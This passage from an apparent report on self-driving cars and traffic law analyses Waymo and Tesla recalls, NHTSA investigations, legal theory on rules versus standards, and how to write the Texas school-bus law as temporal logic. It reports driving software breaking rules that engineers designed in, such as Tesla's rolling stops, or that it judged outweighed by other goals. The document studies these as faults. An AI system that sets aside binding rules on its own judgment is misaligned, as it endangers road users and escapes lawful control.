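On 19 November, the day it filed the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another, after a collision, over junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

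On this account, the car at first read the officer's signal correctly and obeyed it. The order still applied after the officer disappeared from view, and a human driver would have remembered it. A driving policy that chooses each move only from current sensor data has no such memory unless engineers or training provide one, so it could stop obeying the order when a passing truck blocks its view of the officer.

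Waymo's short public description does not establish that this happened. The software could have stored the officer's order for a few seconds and then discarded it, or misread the officer's next gesture. Whatever the cause, an officer is harder to keep track of than a traffic light. The car's stored map includes the light's position, so the software can detect that a signal should be there even when a truck hides it, but the map cannot show where an officer will be standing.

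Hogan says a software update would also have to account for the possibility that the person waving cars through a red light might not be a police officer, or that an officer might direct a robotaxi onto a highway where its operator doesn't allow it to drive.

Waymo finished installing this fix on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. It had not finished a fix for the closed lanes, so it kept its cars off freeways in the meantime.

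### A flood that the car detected

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. Waymo wrote that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". An investigator can therefore rule out a complete failure of perception and look at how the car chose its response.

Waymo did not explain why the car only slowed down when it should have stopped, but two details in the filing suggest possible reasons. The word "potentially" implies that the software was uncertain how bad the flood was, and it may have needed more certainty to stop. The defect also applies only to "higher speed roadways", where stopping in the lane risks a crash from behind. The software may have given too much weight to that risk relative to the danger of the water, which would make this fault similar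 to the May construction-zone fault.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its software may drive. It defined the recalled product as the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026", so the same software no longer counts as the recalled product once the new limits apply.

Waymo applied these limits on the day of the incident, but they protect only against floods that someone anticipates. A car that came upon an unexpected flood would presumably still slow down and drive in. In its acknowledgement letter, NHTSA entered "Remedy Not Supplied" and required Waymo to file an amended report describing a permanent fix.

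### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's February 2022 recall, number 22V-037, dealt with a violation that engineers had built in deliberately. FSD Beta, the test version of FSD at the time, included a function that let the car roll through an all-way stop. Tesla told NHTSA that the car could do this only if it was travelling at less than 5.6 mph, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or lower, visibility was sufficient, and the system had detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

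These are sensible tests of whether rolling through would endanger anyone, but the law requires a full stop regardless. After discussions with NHTSA, Tesla disabled the function in an over-the-air update to 53,822 cars.

A year later Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD Beta (recall 23V-085). The system could enter a stop-sign junction without stopping completely, enter a junction on a steady yellow light without due caution, or drive straight on from a turn-only lane. It could also respond too little to changes in the speed limit. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but issued the recall, again with a software update. The published descriptions covered the cars' behavior much better than its causes. Tesla had already removed the rolling-stop function, so the incomplete stops in the second recall presumably had some other cause.

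In early 2024 Tesla began replacing the software involved in both recalls with version 12. According to its release notes, version 12 uses one end-to-end neural network for city driving in place of more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. The 2022 and 2023 recalls therefore provide little evidence about a policy that learned to drive from people.

### Red lights and wrong-way driving

NHTSA opened its investigation of traffic violations by FSD, PE25012, on 7 October 2025. By then it had 58 reports, which described 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). Forty-four of the reports were complaints from the public. The other 14 came from the media or from the crash reports that companies must file under a federal order.

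Most of the reports described cars that ran a red light, or that moved into an opposing lane, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. For red lights, NHTSA had six crash reports, four of them with injuries, as well as 18 complaints and a media report. A smaller group of reports described cars that went straight on from turn-only lanes or turned from lanes meant for going straight. The reports about turn-only lanes resemble the problem in the 2023 recall, but they do not show that its remedy failed, because the newer software might have the same fault for a new reason.

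Because FSD is a supervised system, NHTSA treats the driver as "fully responsible at all times", including for obeying traffic laws. The investigation therefore focuses on whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that even an attentive driver has no time to intervene. Some cars reportedly moved into an opposing lane with little notice, so drivers who did not prevent a violation may have had no real chance to do so.

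According to the opening document, in at least some of the red-light cases the car stopped completely and then drove into the junction while the light was still red. As in the school bus cases, the first stop suggests that the car had detected the red light. But it could later have misread the signal or mistaken another lane's green light for its own. The document also records some complainants' allegations that the car's display showed the wrong signal state, which would point to a perception error.

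Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable, and understood that Tesla had since taken action to address it there, though nobody has said publicly what Tesla changed. Repeated failures at one junction suggest a local cause, such as an unusual arrangement of signals or an error in the map data, because a general tendency to run red lights would show up at many junctions.

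NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) lists 80 reports received by 3 December: 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 crash reports. The agency wrote only that these "may relate" to the alleged defect, so the total is not a count of confirmed violations, and two reports can describe the same event. Most of the increase since October came from complaints, which people may have been more willing to file once the investigation was in the news.

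The same letter is a good guide to the evidence needed to identify a cause. For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to cover how the system classified the traffic signal, whether that classification was accurate or conflicted with the map, what the car planned to do, what it showed the driver, and how the driver steered, braked or accelerated.

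An investigator can use those records to narrow down the cause of a violation. If the system logged a red light as green, perception was at fault, or perhaps the map. If it logged the light as red but planned to drive through, planning was at fault. If it planned to wait but the driver pressed the accelerator, the driver was at fault. The agency also asked which FSD version each car was running. The investigation covers both FSD (Supervised) and FSD (Beta), so without the version nobody can tell whether an incident involved the end-to-end network or the older code.

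Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but it asked for more time. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 15 January, reports that Tesla had searched its files for words suggesting a traffic violation and still had 8,313 records to review by hand. Tesla explained that the search had returned a large volume of items unrelated to traffic violations, so the figure should not be read as a count of violations. It expected to review about 300 records a day, and then to prepare detailed answers on about ten incidents a week.

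In March, NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline to 13 April for answers about its own tests and software changes. NHTSA's second *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) also records an agreement that these answers would cover only FSD (Supervised), so they may leave out the changes Tesla made to FSD Beta after the 2022 and 2023 recalls. At that point the case was still a preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA had not announced a finding on the cause.

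A petition in October 2026 concerned school-zone speed limits. Any interested person can petition NHTSA to consider whether a vehicle has a defect, and the agency has 120 days to grant or deny the request. A petition shows that someone has alleged a problem, so it is weaker evidence than a recall or even an open investigation.

### Why the vehicle counts differ

Waymo's filings give a different number of vehicles for each recall. The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles and the June construction-zone recall covered 3,871, although the June recall has the narrower definition. It includes only fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway driving, whereas the flood recall includes fifth- and sixth-generation systems on all kinds of road. The June number is probably higher because the fleet was growing and that recall counts vehicles up to 19 May, while the flood recall counts them only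 up to 20 April.

Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for the November recalls, apparently the entire driverless fleet of both generations. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report that gave 3,871, which is the June figure and was probably carried over by mistake. The school bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles in 2025, but NHTSA's query into the same recall covers only 2,895. Some of the original cars may have left the fleet since.

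These totals count vehicles equipped with the software, not vehicles that broke a rule. Waymo listed 13 entries into construction zones in a recall of 3,871 vehicles, and estimated that 100% of them had the defect because a software fault exists in every car that runs the software. The gap is wider for Tesla, because the 2,882,566 vehicles in PE25012 are NHTSA's estimate of all those that have been equipped with FSD, whether or not their owners use it. That may be why the figure is higher than the 2.4 million in the agency's inquiry into crashes in poor visibility. To get closer to a rate of violations, NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each month with FSD engaged.

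### Which violations learning could explain

Engineers wrote the conditions for Tesla's rolling stops, so learning did not cause them. Learning also doesn't explain the remote assistant's wrong answer about a school bus. In the school bus violations of autumn 2025, a feature that Waymo told NHTSA it had designed acted on a prediction that was probably learned, so both design and learning may have contributed.

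Most of the other Waymo cases began when the car failed to recognise something or lost sight of it. Waymo's perception is partly learned, so training may well be responsible, for instance if the recorded data had too few examples of cones in a particular arrangement. More examples of closures might fix a network that has not learned to recognise a closed lane, but they would not necessarily fix one that has learned to drive into lanes it recognises as closed.

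Only a few cases could be of that more troubling kind. The most likely are the Waymo cars in the Bay Area that prioritized other hazards and the Teslas that stopped at a red light and then drove through it. The evidence for both is incomplete. Waymo has not disclosed whether its engineers specified the ranking of hazards or the system learned it in training, and Tesla has not published its records of what its cars perceived.

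| Case | Stated cause | Category | Could learning be to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla rolling stops, 2022 recall | A function allowed them below 5.6 mph | Designed in | No |
| Waymo school buses, autumn 2025 | A feature for making way acted on a wrong prediction | Designed in | In part, through the prediction |
| Waymo construction zones, Phoenix, April 2026 | Cars did not recognise ramp closure signs | Not perceived | Yes, in perception |
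| Waymo closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Cars improperly recognised closed lanes and failed to avoid them | Not perceived, at least in part | Yes, in perception |
| Waymo hand-directed junction, 2026 | Something obstructed the car's view of the officer | Not perceived | Possibly |
| Waymo construction zones, Bay Area, May 2026 | Cars put other hazards first and/or did not recognise the zone | Outranked by another goal, not perceived, or both | Possibly, in either part |
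| Waymo school bus, 12 January 2026 | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer | Human error | Not for the answer |
| Waymo flooded road, April 2026 | None given; the car detected the water but only slowed | Unknown | Possibly |
| Waymo police traffic break, November 2026 | None given | Unknown | Possibly |
| Tesla stop signs and yellow lights, 2023 recall | Behaviour described, mechanism not | Unknown | Possibly, but much of the code was hand-written |
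| Tesla red lights and wrong-way driving, PE25012 | None yet; NHTSA has asked for the data | Unknown | Possibly, depending on the software version |

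## Deciding which traffic laws to treat as rules and which as standards

A stop sign imposes a bright-line rule, a duty that is triggered by a few plain facts and leaves little to judgment. Tesla's rolling-stop function was therefore illegal even at a quiet junction where a full stop would have achieved nothing. Tesla had treated the stop sign as a standard, a duty that depends on the circumstances, like the duty to drive with reasonable care.

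An engineer has to decide whether to treat each traffic law the car will encounter as a rule or a standard. The car will make rolling stops if it treats a rule as a standard, and it will stay stuck behind a broken-down truck if it treats the law against crossing a solid line as a rule with no exceptions. Lawyers have argued for decades about when legislatures and courts should use rules or standards, and much of their reasoning applies here.

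### What each form costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. A 55 mph limit is a rule, while a ban on excessive speed is a standard, and nobody knows for certain what the ban forbids on a given road until a judge or jury decides.

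Writing a rule is expensive, since someone has to study the roads and choose the number. A standard costs little to write but more each time someone has to apply it. In a simplified form of the argument, let R and S be the one-off costs of writing the rule and the standard, and r and s the costs of applying each on one occasion, including the cost of wrong results. Over n occasions the rule is cheaper when

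R + n·r < S + n·s

If r is smaller than s, the rule is always the better choice once n is large enough. But if the occasions differ a lot from one another, a simple rule will often give the wrong result, which raises r. If r rises above s, as it may, no amount of repetition makes the rule worthwhile. School bus stops are much alike, and Waymo's cars meet thousands of them a week, so a rule is clearly better for them. A street parade with a fallen tree in it is rare and unlike other occasions, so a standard suits it better.

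Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. A rule with ten exceptions is still a rule if lawmakers wrote all ten in advance. Engineers can easily miss this and conclude from the first exception they find that the whole duty is a judgment call.

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the philosopher of law Frederick Schauer examines what it means for a rule to bind. Every rule generalises from some purpose, and the generalisation never fits perfectly. A stop sign is meant to prevent crashes. It is over-inclusive because it also covers an empty junction at three in the morning, and under-inclusive because it does nothing about a driver who stops fully and then pulls out in front of a cyclist. For Schauer, the rule binds only if the driver has a reason to stop even at the empty junction, where stopping does nothing to prevent a crash. A driver who stops only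 when they judge that it would help is treating the sign as a rule of thumb.

Schauer defends following rules that are known to give some wrong answers, on the grounds that people who depart from a rule whenever they think its purpose allows will sometimes be mistaken. A rule is worth having if obeying it in genuine exceptions does less harm than making exceptions by mistake. The school bus recall is a clear case of a mistaken exception, in which Waymo's software treated its car as blocking a bus and drove off.

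Schauer's argument for the full stop is somewhat weaker if software can tell an empty junction from a busy one far more reliably than people can, since better decision-makers may need fewer rules. The argument holds up better where other people rely on the rule. A child who steps out in front of a school bus relies on the traffic staying still, and so does the bus driver who opened the door. Waymo told KXAN that its cars had proceeded cautiously when nobody was in their path. That response addresses the purpose of the law, but not the need for children and bus drivers to be able to count on traffic staying still.

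In *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992), the constitutional scholar Kathleen Sullivan laid out the arguments for rules and for standards and found that both sides appeal to the same values. Supporters of rules call them fair because they treat like cases alike and restrain biased officials, while supporters of standards think it fairer not to force the same result on cases that differ in a way that matters. Rules let people plan, but standards can adapt as conditions change. Rules also leave the hard decisions to whoever drafts them, whereas under a standard the person deciding the case has to face those decisions and give reasons. That last argument for standards is weaker for a car, which decides many times a second and may produce no reasons that anyone can read.

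### Two railway crossings and a Montana highway

Nathan Goodman was driving a truck over a railway crossing when a train travelling at 60 mph or more killed him. A railway building had hidden the line until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. He had slowed to 5 or 6 mph, and his widow's lawyers argued that he had only a second and a half in which to react. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Company v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that Goodman was responsible for his own death. A driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is near must stop and get out to look, Holmes wrote, though few drivers would need to do more than stop and look. Juries usually decide what counts as due care, but Holmes thought that when the right conduct is clear, courts should lay it down "once for all". (He called this a "standard". In Kaplow's terms it is a rule.)

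The duty to get out of the vehicle and look lasted less than seven years as a general rule, until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co.* (1934). John Pokora had stopped his truck at a crossing where box cars on a side track blocked his view. He listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove on, and a passenger train going at an unlawful 25 or 30 mph hit him on the main line. Justice Benjamin Cardozo refused to hold that Pokora should have got out, because whatever he saw on foot might have been out of date by the time he got back in and drove forward. Cardozo left it to a jury to decide whether Pokora had been careless.

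Cardozo still allowed courts to declare rules of conduct, but a rule had to come from "the facts of life", and breaking it had to be negligence so obvious that no candid person could think otherwise. Holmes's duty failed because, at an ordinary kind of crossing, a driver could obey it perfectly and be no safer. Before hard-coding an action, an engineer can likewise check whether it is still possible and still does some good in the common variants of a situation. Staying stopped for a school bus passes this check, but stopping dead for any water on the road might fail it on a freeway with traffic close behind.

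Montana had the opposite problem. From December 1995, when the national speed limit ended, until 1999, the state had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars. Drivers only had to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions". On a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko in daylight for about eight miles at a steady 85 mph. The road was dry and nearly empty, and Stanko's Camaro was almost new, but the road was narrow and had hills, curves and no shoulders. The officer considered 85 unsafe but gave no opinion on what speed would have been safe.

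In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), a majority of the Montana Supreme Court struck down, as too vague, the part of the state's speed law that set no numerical limit. The majority objected that the law listed traffic, brakes, vehicle weight, gradient, road surface and visibility without indicating how to weight them. When the judges asked the state's attorney general at what speed a driver on a clear, dry, quiet interstate could be sure of obeying the law, he answered that it depended on where the driver was and ultimately on an officer's discretion. About 190 officers were on the road, with no specific guidelines.

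The court split 4–3 in *State v. Stanko*, according to Truck News' *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits*. Justice Regnier dissented, first asking whether the law reached any constitutionally protected conduct. The majority stopped the state from punishing speed by itself without telling drivers which speed was illegal, but left Montana's laws against careless and reckless driving in place.

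An engineer who tried to build the old Montana law into a car would have faced the problem the judges described, even though a car has no due process right to fair warning. The engineer would have had to invent a weight for each factor.

The present law, in Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2023), combines a rule with a standard. It caps speed at 80 mph on interstates outside larger urban areas, and at 70 by day and 65 by night on most other roads. A driver overtaking on a two-lane road may exceed the cap by 10 mph, but only in a marked passing zone. Even below the cap, drivers must slow to whatever speed is "reasonable and prudent" for the traffic, visibility, weather and road. This is a good model for a driving policy because the rule excludes some speeds and the standard governs the choice among the rest. The overtaking clause also supports Kaplow's point about complexity,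 since the exception, like the limit, depends on plain facts.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Even a numerical limit leaves something to interpret. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, by law professor Woodrow Hartzog with Greg Conti, Lisa Shay and John Nelson, tested what happens when programmers turn a traffic law into code. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) covers the presentation of the experiment. Speeding looked like the ideal candidate because, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog explains, it is a strict liability offence, meaning that a court need not ask what the driver knew or intended.

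The researchers recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave 52 programmers the data and the speed limits. Each worked alone to write a program that would detect violations and issue mock tickets. The researchers told one group to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent. They gave a third group a written specification that had been through legal review.

For the same drive, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Slashdot's *Speeding Ticket Robots* (2013) quotes the researchers as saying that this was partly because programmers had to decide whether each reading was a separate offence or whether an unbroken run counted as one. With one reading a second, five minutes at 56 mph in a 55 zone could mean 300 tickets, or one, or none if the programmer allowed a small tolerance. The written specification reduced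 the disagreement but did not end it. Hartzog is quoted in Stanford CIS's *If you hate red-light cameras, you’ll really hate speeding ticket robots* as saying that converting a simple law into code is "significantly more complicated than one thought".

The designer of a driving policy can still treat speed limits as rules. The programmers had no legal training, and they were automating enforcement, which requires deciding how many offences occurred and which are too trivial to punish. Obeying the limit is easier, because a car that never exceeds it complies under every reading, from the strictest to the most lenient. Choosing the strictest reading resolves many ambiguities, as long as it doesn't lead the car to break another law.

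Anyone who judges the car also has to decide how to count violations. A Waymo that drives past a school bus's first stop arm, brakes, and then passes the second might have committed one violation or two, and a violation rate means little until someone decides which.

### Would better prediction end the choice?

Casey and Niblett (2015; journal version 2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, argue that technology will make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a command for each possible situation. A citizen would receive the right command, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive, at the moment of acting. This command would be as clear as a rule and as closely fitted to the circumstances as a standard. For example, a driver might see a speed limit on the dashboard that changed with the weather, the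 traffic and the driver's own record.

Part of this already exists for driving. A driving policy takes in the scene and produces one specific action, which is close to what a micro-directive would do. Tesla's rolling stop was a crude version. The software checked the speed, visibility and surrounding traffic, then let the car roll through the stop.

But Tesla's software had no authority to give that permission. In the scheme that Casey and Niblett describe, the commands carry out goals that lawmakers have chosen. A manufacturer whose car works out its own exceptions is using the technology of micro-directives without goals set by a legislature. Until a legislature adopts such a system, a stop sign requires a full stop, however good the car's predictions are.

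Someone would also have to state the goal precisely, as the pair later acknowledged. A program designed only to minimise accidents would set every speed limit to zero. To get a usable limit, lawmakers would have to assign numerical weights to travel time, injuries, fuel and pollution. Today they can avoid this by choosing a limit of 55 without explaining why. The program would contain the weights that the Montana court found missing, which had been left to the officer's judgment.

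Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, objects on grounds of accountability. He argues that automating a legal decision moves human judgment from judges and officials to programmers, and that the people subject to the decision cannot hold anyone to account unless a responsible person can explain it in ordinary language. He expects most attempts to rewrite legal rules as code to fail, just as attempts to replace all standards with rules did. His main targets are fines that nobody can appeal and software that stands in for lawyers, so the objection applies less directly to a car designed only to obey stop signs, but it applies fully to a car whose software determines when to ignore one.

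Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* also expects computation to change the law, but argues that it will favour standards, because easier search and prediction will help people work out in advance how a court would apply one. That may be right for contracts or taxes, where there are many past decisions. But few courts have yet ruled on how a driverless car should behave, so software has little to base predictions on.

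Rules and standards also work differently when nobody enforces them. According to *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021), a state that fails to enforce a rule sends a fairly clear signal, and people learn how far they can break it with impunity. Under an unenforced standard, they are less sure what they can get away with and may comply anyway. Drivers who have learned that police ignore 5 mph over the limit fit this account. An imitation-trained policy learns from recordings of their driving, which may contain the rule as police enforce it rather than as lawmakers wrote it.

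### What training on averages does to a rule

A rule makes certain facts decisive. If a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing, a driver may not pass it, whatever else is in the scene. A policy that follows a rule gives the illegal action zero probability whenever the triggering facts hold.

Ordinary training contains no such instruction. Imitation learning minimises an average error, and reward training maximises an expected total score. Both are sums, so good results in some places can offset a bad result in another. Suppose that school bus stops make up one in 100,000 training examples, and that the error on any one example cannot exceed 1. Getting every school bus stop wrong would add at most 0.00001 to the average error. Engineers can give those examples more weight, and would be wise to, but good results elsewhere can still offset errors on them.

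The trained policy responds to the whole scene at once. A school bus's flashing lights make it more likely to stay stopped. An open lane, a long wait or a line of other cars going past may make it more likely to go, depending on the training data. A judge applies a standard in a similar way, by considering all the circumstances and deciding what was reasonable. In Schauer's terms, the policy has learned a rule of thumb. It stops for school buses to the extent that stopping was usual or rewarded in similar situations during training.

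A trained policy can still follow rules. If every recorded driver stopped for every bus, a network could learn to stop almost every time, and an observer couldn't distinguish it from a system with a hard-coded rule. But training doesn't guarantee that the network will stop in an unusual scene, such as a bus at an odd angle across a driveway, where there are few examples and other features weigh heavily on its decision.

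Engineers can also turn a rule into a standard deliberately, as Tesla did with its hand-written rolling stop and Waymo did with its feature for making way. So an investigator who finds that a car's software traded a rule off against another goal has found a fault, but doesn't yet know whether the fault was learned.

### What the law expects of a driverless car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies mainly on standards. To be authorised as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without human control or monitoring. The Act defines "legally" as having "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The government must also write a statement of safety principles intended to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. The careful and competent driver resembles the reasonable person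 in negligence law and leaves about as much to judgment.

Under this approach, the authorities accept that a fleet will commit some infractions and judge whether there are too many. The old traffic rules remain in force, and under the Act individual infractions can still lead to regulatory action against the company responsible for the vehicle. But a system could qualify for the road with a small, known rate of red-light violations if the authorities found that rate acceptable.

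American states have mostly kept their existing traffic rules and decided who answers for a breach. A 2017 Texas law made the owner of the automated driving system the "operator" under traffic law, even when the owner is not in the car, and required the vehicle to be capable of obeying traffic laws. This allowed Austin's school district to send Waymo the same kind of citations it sends other drivers. In California, a law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car commits a moving violation. Both laws count each violation separately. The discussion of testing covers whether a good average safety record should excuse a violation.

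Federal defect law also applies a standard, which is whether a car poses an unreasonable risk. Passing a stopped school bus once can therefore be a clear traffic violation in Austin but only one piece of evidence of a defect under federal law. A company that designs only to meet the federal standard may build a car that is acceptably safe but regularly breaks traffic laws.

### Sorting the duties

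The theory and the cases suggest five questions to put to any traffic duty before deciding how the software should handle it.

1. Does the text leave anything to the driver? Words such as "reasonable", "necessary" or "due caution" are the mark of a standard.
2. Can the car establish the triggering facts from its sensors and map?
3. Does the situation come up often, and in much the same form?
4. Has the law listed its exceptions, and do plain facts trigger those too?
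5. Is obeying still possible, and reasonably safe, in the ordinary variants of the situation?

The answer to the first question determines what the law requires. If the text leaves nothing to the driver's judgment, the duty is a rule, and a manufacturer cannot treat it as a standard just because the other answers are inconvenient. Those answers show how hard the rule will be to follow, and where the car may need tighter operating limits or human help. A manufacturer may, however, turn a standard into an internal rule, for instance by capping the car's speed in fog, as long as the cap is at least as cautious as the standard requires.

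Several duties from the recalls are easy to sort.

| Duty | Form | What the car has to establish or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stop fully at a stop sign | Rule | Whether there is a sign, and whether the car has stopped |
| Stay under the speed limit | Rule | The limit on this road, and the car's speed |
| Slow down for conditions | Standard | Traffic, visibility, weather and road surface |
| Keep out of a coned-off lane | Rule | Whether these cones close this lane, which can be hard to see |
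| Enter on a yellow light only with due caution | Standard | Distance, speed, and who is close behind |
| Avoid floodwater | Standard | Depth, and the danger of stopping here |

The school bus duty looks just as easy to treat as a rule. Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code requires a driver to stop for a school bus that has stopped for a student with its signals on. The driver may go when the bus moves off, when the signals go off, or when the bus driver waves the car on. A driver on the other side of a physically divided highway does not have to stop. These exceptions are all questions of fact, and none of them lets a car go because it infers that the bus driver wants it out of the way. The stored map can record which roads are divided. Reading a bus driver's wave is harder, but the car can ignore that exception, since it will only wait longer than it has to. Other states have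 different exceptions, so the software also needs to track which state the car is in.

British drivers face a similar conflict when an ambulance comes up behind them at a red light. Under the Highway Code, they should let it pass while complying with all traffic signs, so obeying the light takes priority over making way, just as staying stopped for the bus did in Waymo's remedy.

A double line blocked by a parked truck is more difficult, because the law puts a standard inside an exception to a rule. Under rule 129 of the Highway Code, a driver may not cross a double white line when the nearer line is solid, with a few exceptions. The driver may cross "if necessary", provided the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle, or a cyclist, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. Texas similarly lets a driver go left of the centre of the road when an obstruction makes it necessary,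 as long as the driver gives way to oncoming traffic that poses an immediate hazard.

The software can handle this in two steps. It first has to establish that something stationary is blocking the lane. Until then, no exception applies and the car must not cross the line. The driving policy then determines whether crossing is necessary and whether enough of the oncoming lane is clear. Most of the risk is in the first step, because a parked truck and a truck waiting at the back of a queue can look identical from behind. If the software mistakes a queued truck for a parked one, the car will try to overtake the queue on the wrong side of the road.

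Texas, like other states, requires drivers to obey a traffic signal unless a police officer directs otherwise. A red light is therefore not negotiable even though an officer can wave cars through it, because the law ranks the officer's instruction above the signal. The car should follow that ranking rather than weigh the officer against the light, or either of them against the delay.

Recognising the officer is the part that requires judgment, because a person in a bright vest may be a police officer, a construction worker or somebody playing a prank. Wrongly obeying a stranger's signal to stop usually loses the car a little time, but wrongly obeying a signal to go sends it through a red light into cross traffic. A cautiously designed car would therefore stop for almost anyone, go only for someone it had identified with high confidence, and ask remote assistance when in doubt. It would also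 have to remember the instruction when a passing truck hides the officer. Waymo's cars may have failed to do this before their November 2026 recall.

Emergencies are the one exception that statutes seldom spell out. Courts in many places will excuse a driver who breaks a rule to prevent something clearly worse, such as swerving over a solid line to miss a child. This defence of necessity is a standard, and in principle it applies to every rule discussed here. A car designed without it may hit the child, but a car whose policy can invoke it freely can use it to get around any rule. The Waymos that entered Bay Area construction zones may have done something similar when they gave priority to other freeway hazards. The exception might be safe if it applied only when the car predicts a collision that it cannot prevent by braking in its own lane.

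## Writing a traffic rule so that software can check it

Whether a driver has broken the Texas school bus law depends only on facts, but a program cannot check the law as written. It needs a formula that comes out true or false for any recorded drive. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) used a four-step method for German motorways that also works for the Texas law. They collected the statutes and court decisions behind each rule, restated the rule in ordinary language that a lawyer could check, defined every fact it mentions, and then wrote the formula.

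### The facts in section 545.066

The Texas *Transportation Code* requires a driver to stop "before reaching the school bus" when the bus is operating a visual signal, then wait for one of the three events described in the previous section.

Another section of the code defines the signal. Public.Law's *Tex. Transp. Code Section 547.701* lists four alternately flashing red lights, two at each end of the bus, visible at 500 feet in normal sunlight. Texas DPS, the state police, describes the signal in *DPS Bolsters Efforts to Increase School Bus Safety* (2018) as either flashing red lights or a stop sign, so a cautious program should treat either one as the signal.

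Software also can't infer the duty to stop from the type of vehicle. The Texas Legislature counts a "multifunction school activity bus" as a school bus, although these buses don't need flashing red lights or a stop arm. Drivers don't have to stop for one without a signal.

Each fact needs a source, and most need a threshold that the statute does not supply.

| Fact | Where the car gets it | What the engineer has to choose |
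|---|---|---|
| The bus has stopped | Its tracked speed | The speed that counts as stopped |
| The signal is active | Cameras | How long the lights must stay dark to count as off |
| The car is near the bus | Measured distance | How far away the duty begins |
| The car has reached the bus | Its own position | How much space around the bus to include |
| The car has stopped | Its own speed | The speed that counts as stopped |
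| The bus is on a separate roadway | The stored map | Nothing, if the map is right |

The distance threshold matters because a car may stop at a red light 100 metres short of the bus. If that counted as its stop for the bus, the car would have to stay stopped after the light turned green. The space around the bus should include its sides, because a formula that covered only cars ahead and behind would have missed the Waymo in Atlanta, which approached the bus from the side.

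The code defines separate roadways as those divided by a physical barrier, a space where vehicles may not drive, or a clearly marked section built to impede traffic. A left-turn lane alone is not enough, so software using a map that labels every wide road with a centre lane as "divided" would let cars proceed illegally.

Some rules depend on facts the car cannot detect, such as whether a bus stopped "to receive or discharge a student". In that case, the program has to treat the bus's active signal as proof.

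### From the facts to a formula

Ordinary logic can combine these facts at one instant, but the duty extends over time. Temporal logic adds operators for this. G means that something always holds, F that it eventually holds, and U that one thing holds until another happens.

The school bus rule needs a variant of the "until" operator called weak until, written W. Ordinary until requires the second event to happen at some point. If a bus broke down with its lights flashing, a car that waited behind it to the end of the recording would fail the test. The car would pass the test under weak until, which only requires the first condition to hold for as long as the second event has not occurred.

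Let *duty* be true when the bus has stopped, its signal is active, the car is near but has not reached it, and the bus is not on a separate roadway. Let *released* be true when the bus is moving, its signal is off, or its driver has waved the car on. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then", the rule becomes two formulas:

1. G( duty → (¬reached W (stopped ∨ released)) )
2. G( (duty ∧ stopped) → (stopped W released) )

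The first formula forbids the car from reaching the bus until the car has stopped or been released. The second requires a car that has stopped to stay stopped until it is released. Most of the Waymo cars that paused and then drove round a bus would have satisfied the first and broken the second.

*Released* has to depend on the bus's measured speed, not on a prediction of what the bus will do, because a mistaken prediction caused the recalled cars to start moving.

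An engineer can drop the bus driver's wave from *released*, as the last section suggested. Any drive that satisfies the shorter list also satisfies the full one, so the car will still obey the law. Dropping the code's other exception, which covers a bus in a loading zone beside a controlled-access highway where pedestrians may not cross, is riskier. Stopping there when the law doesn't require it could get the car hit from behind.

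The formulas also don't cover a car that is too close to stop when the duty begins. This should be rare if the car starts braking when it sees the bus's warning lights. Under a 2021 amendment by the Texas Legislature, the bus driver must switch them on when the bus "is being stopped or is stopped", so an approaching car usually gets some warning before the bus has come to rest.

### How badly a car broke the rule

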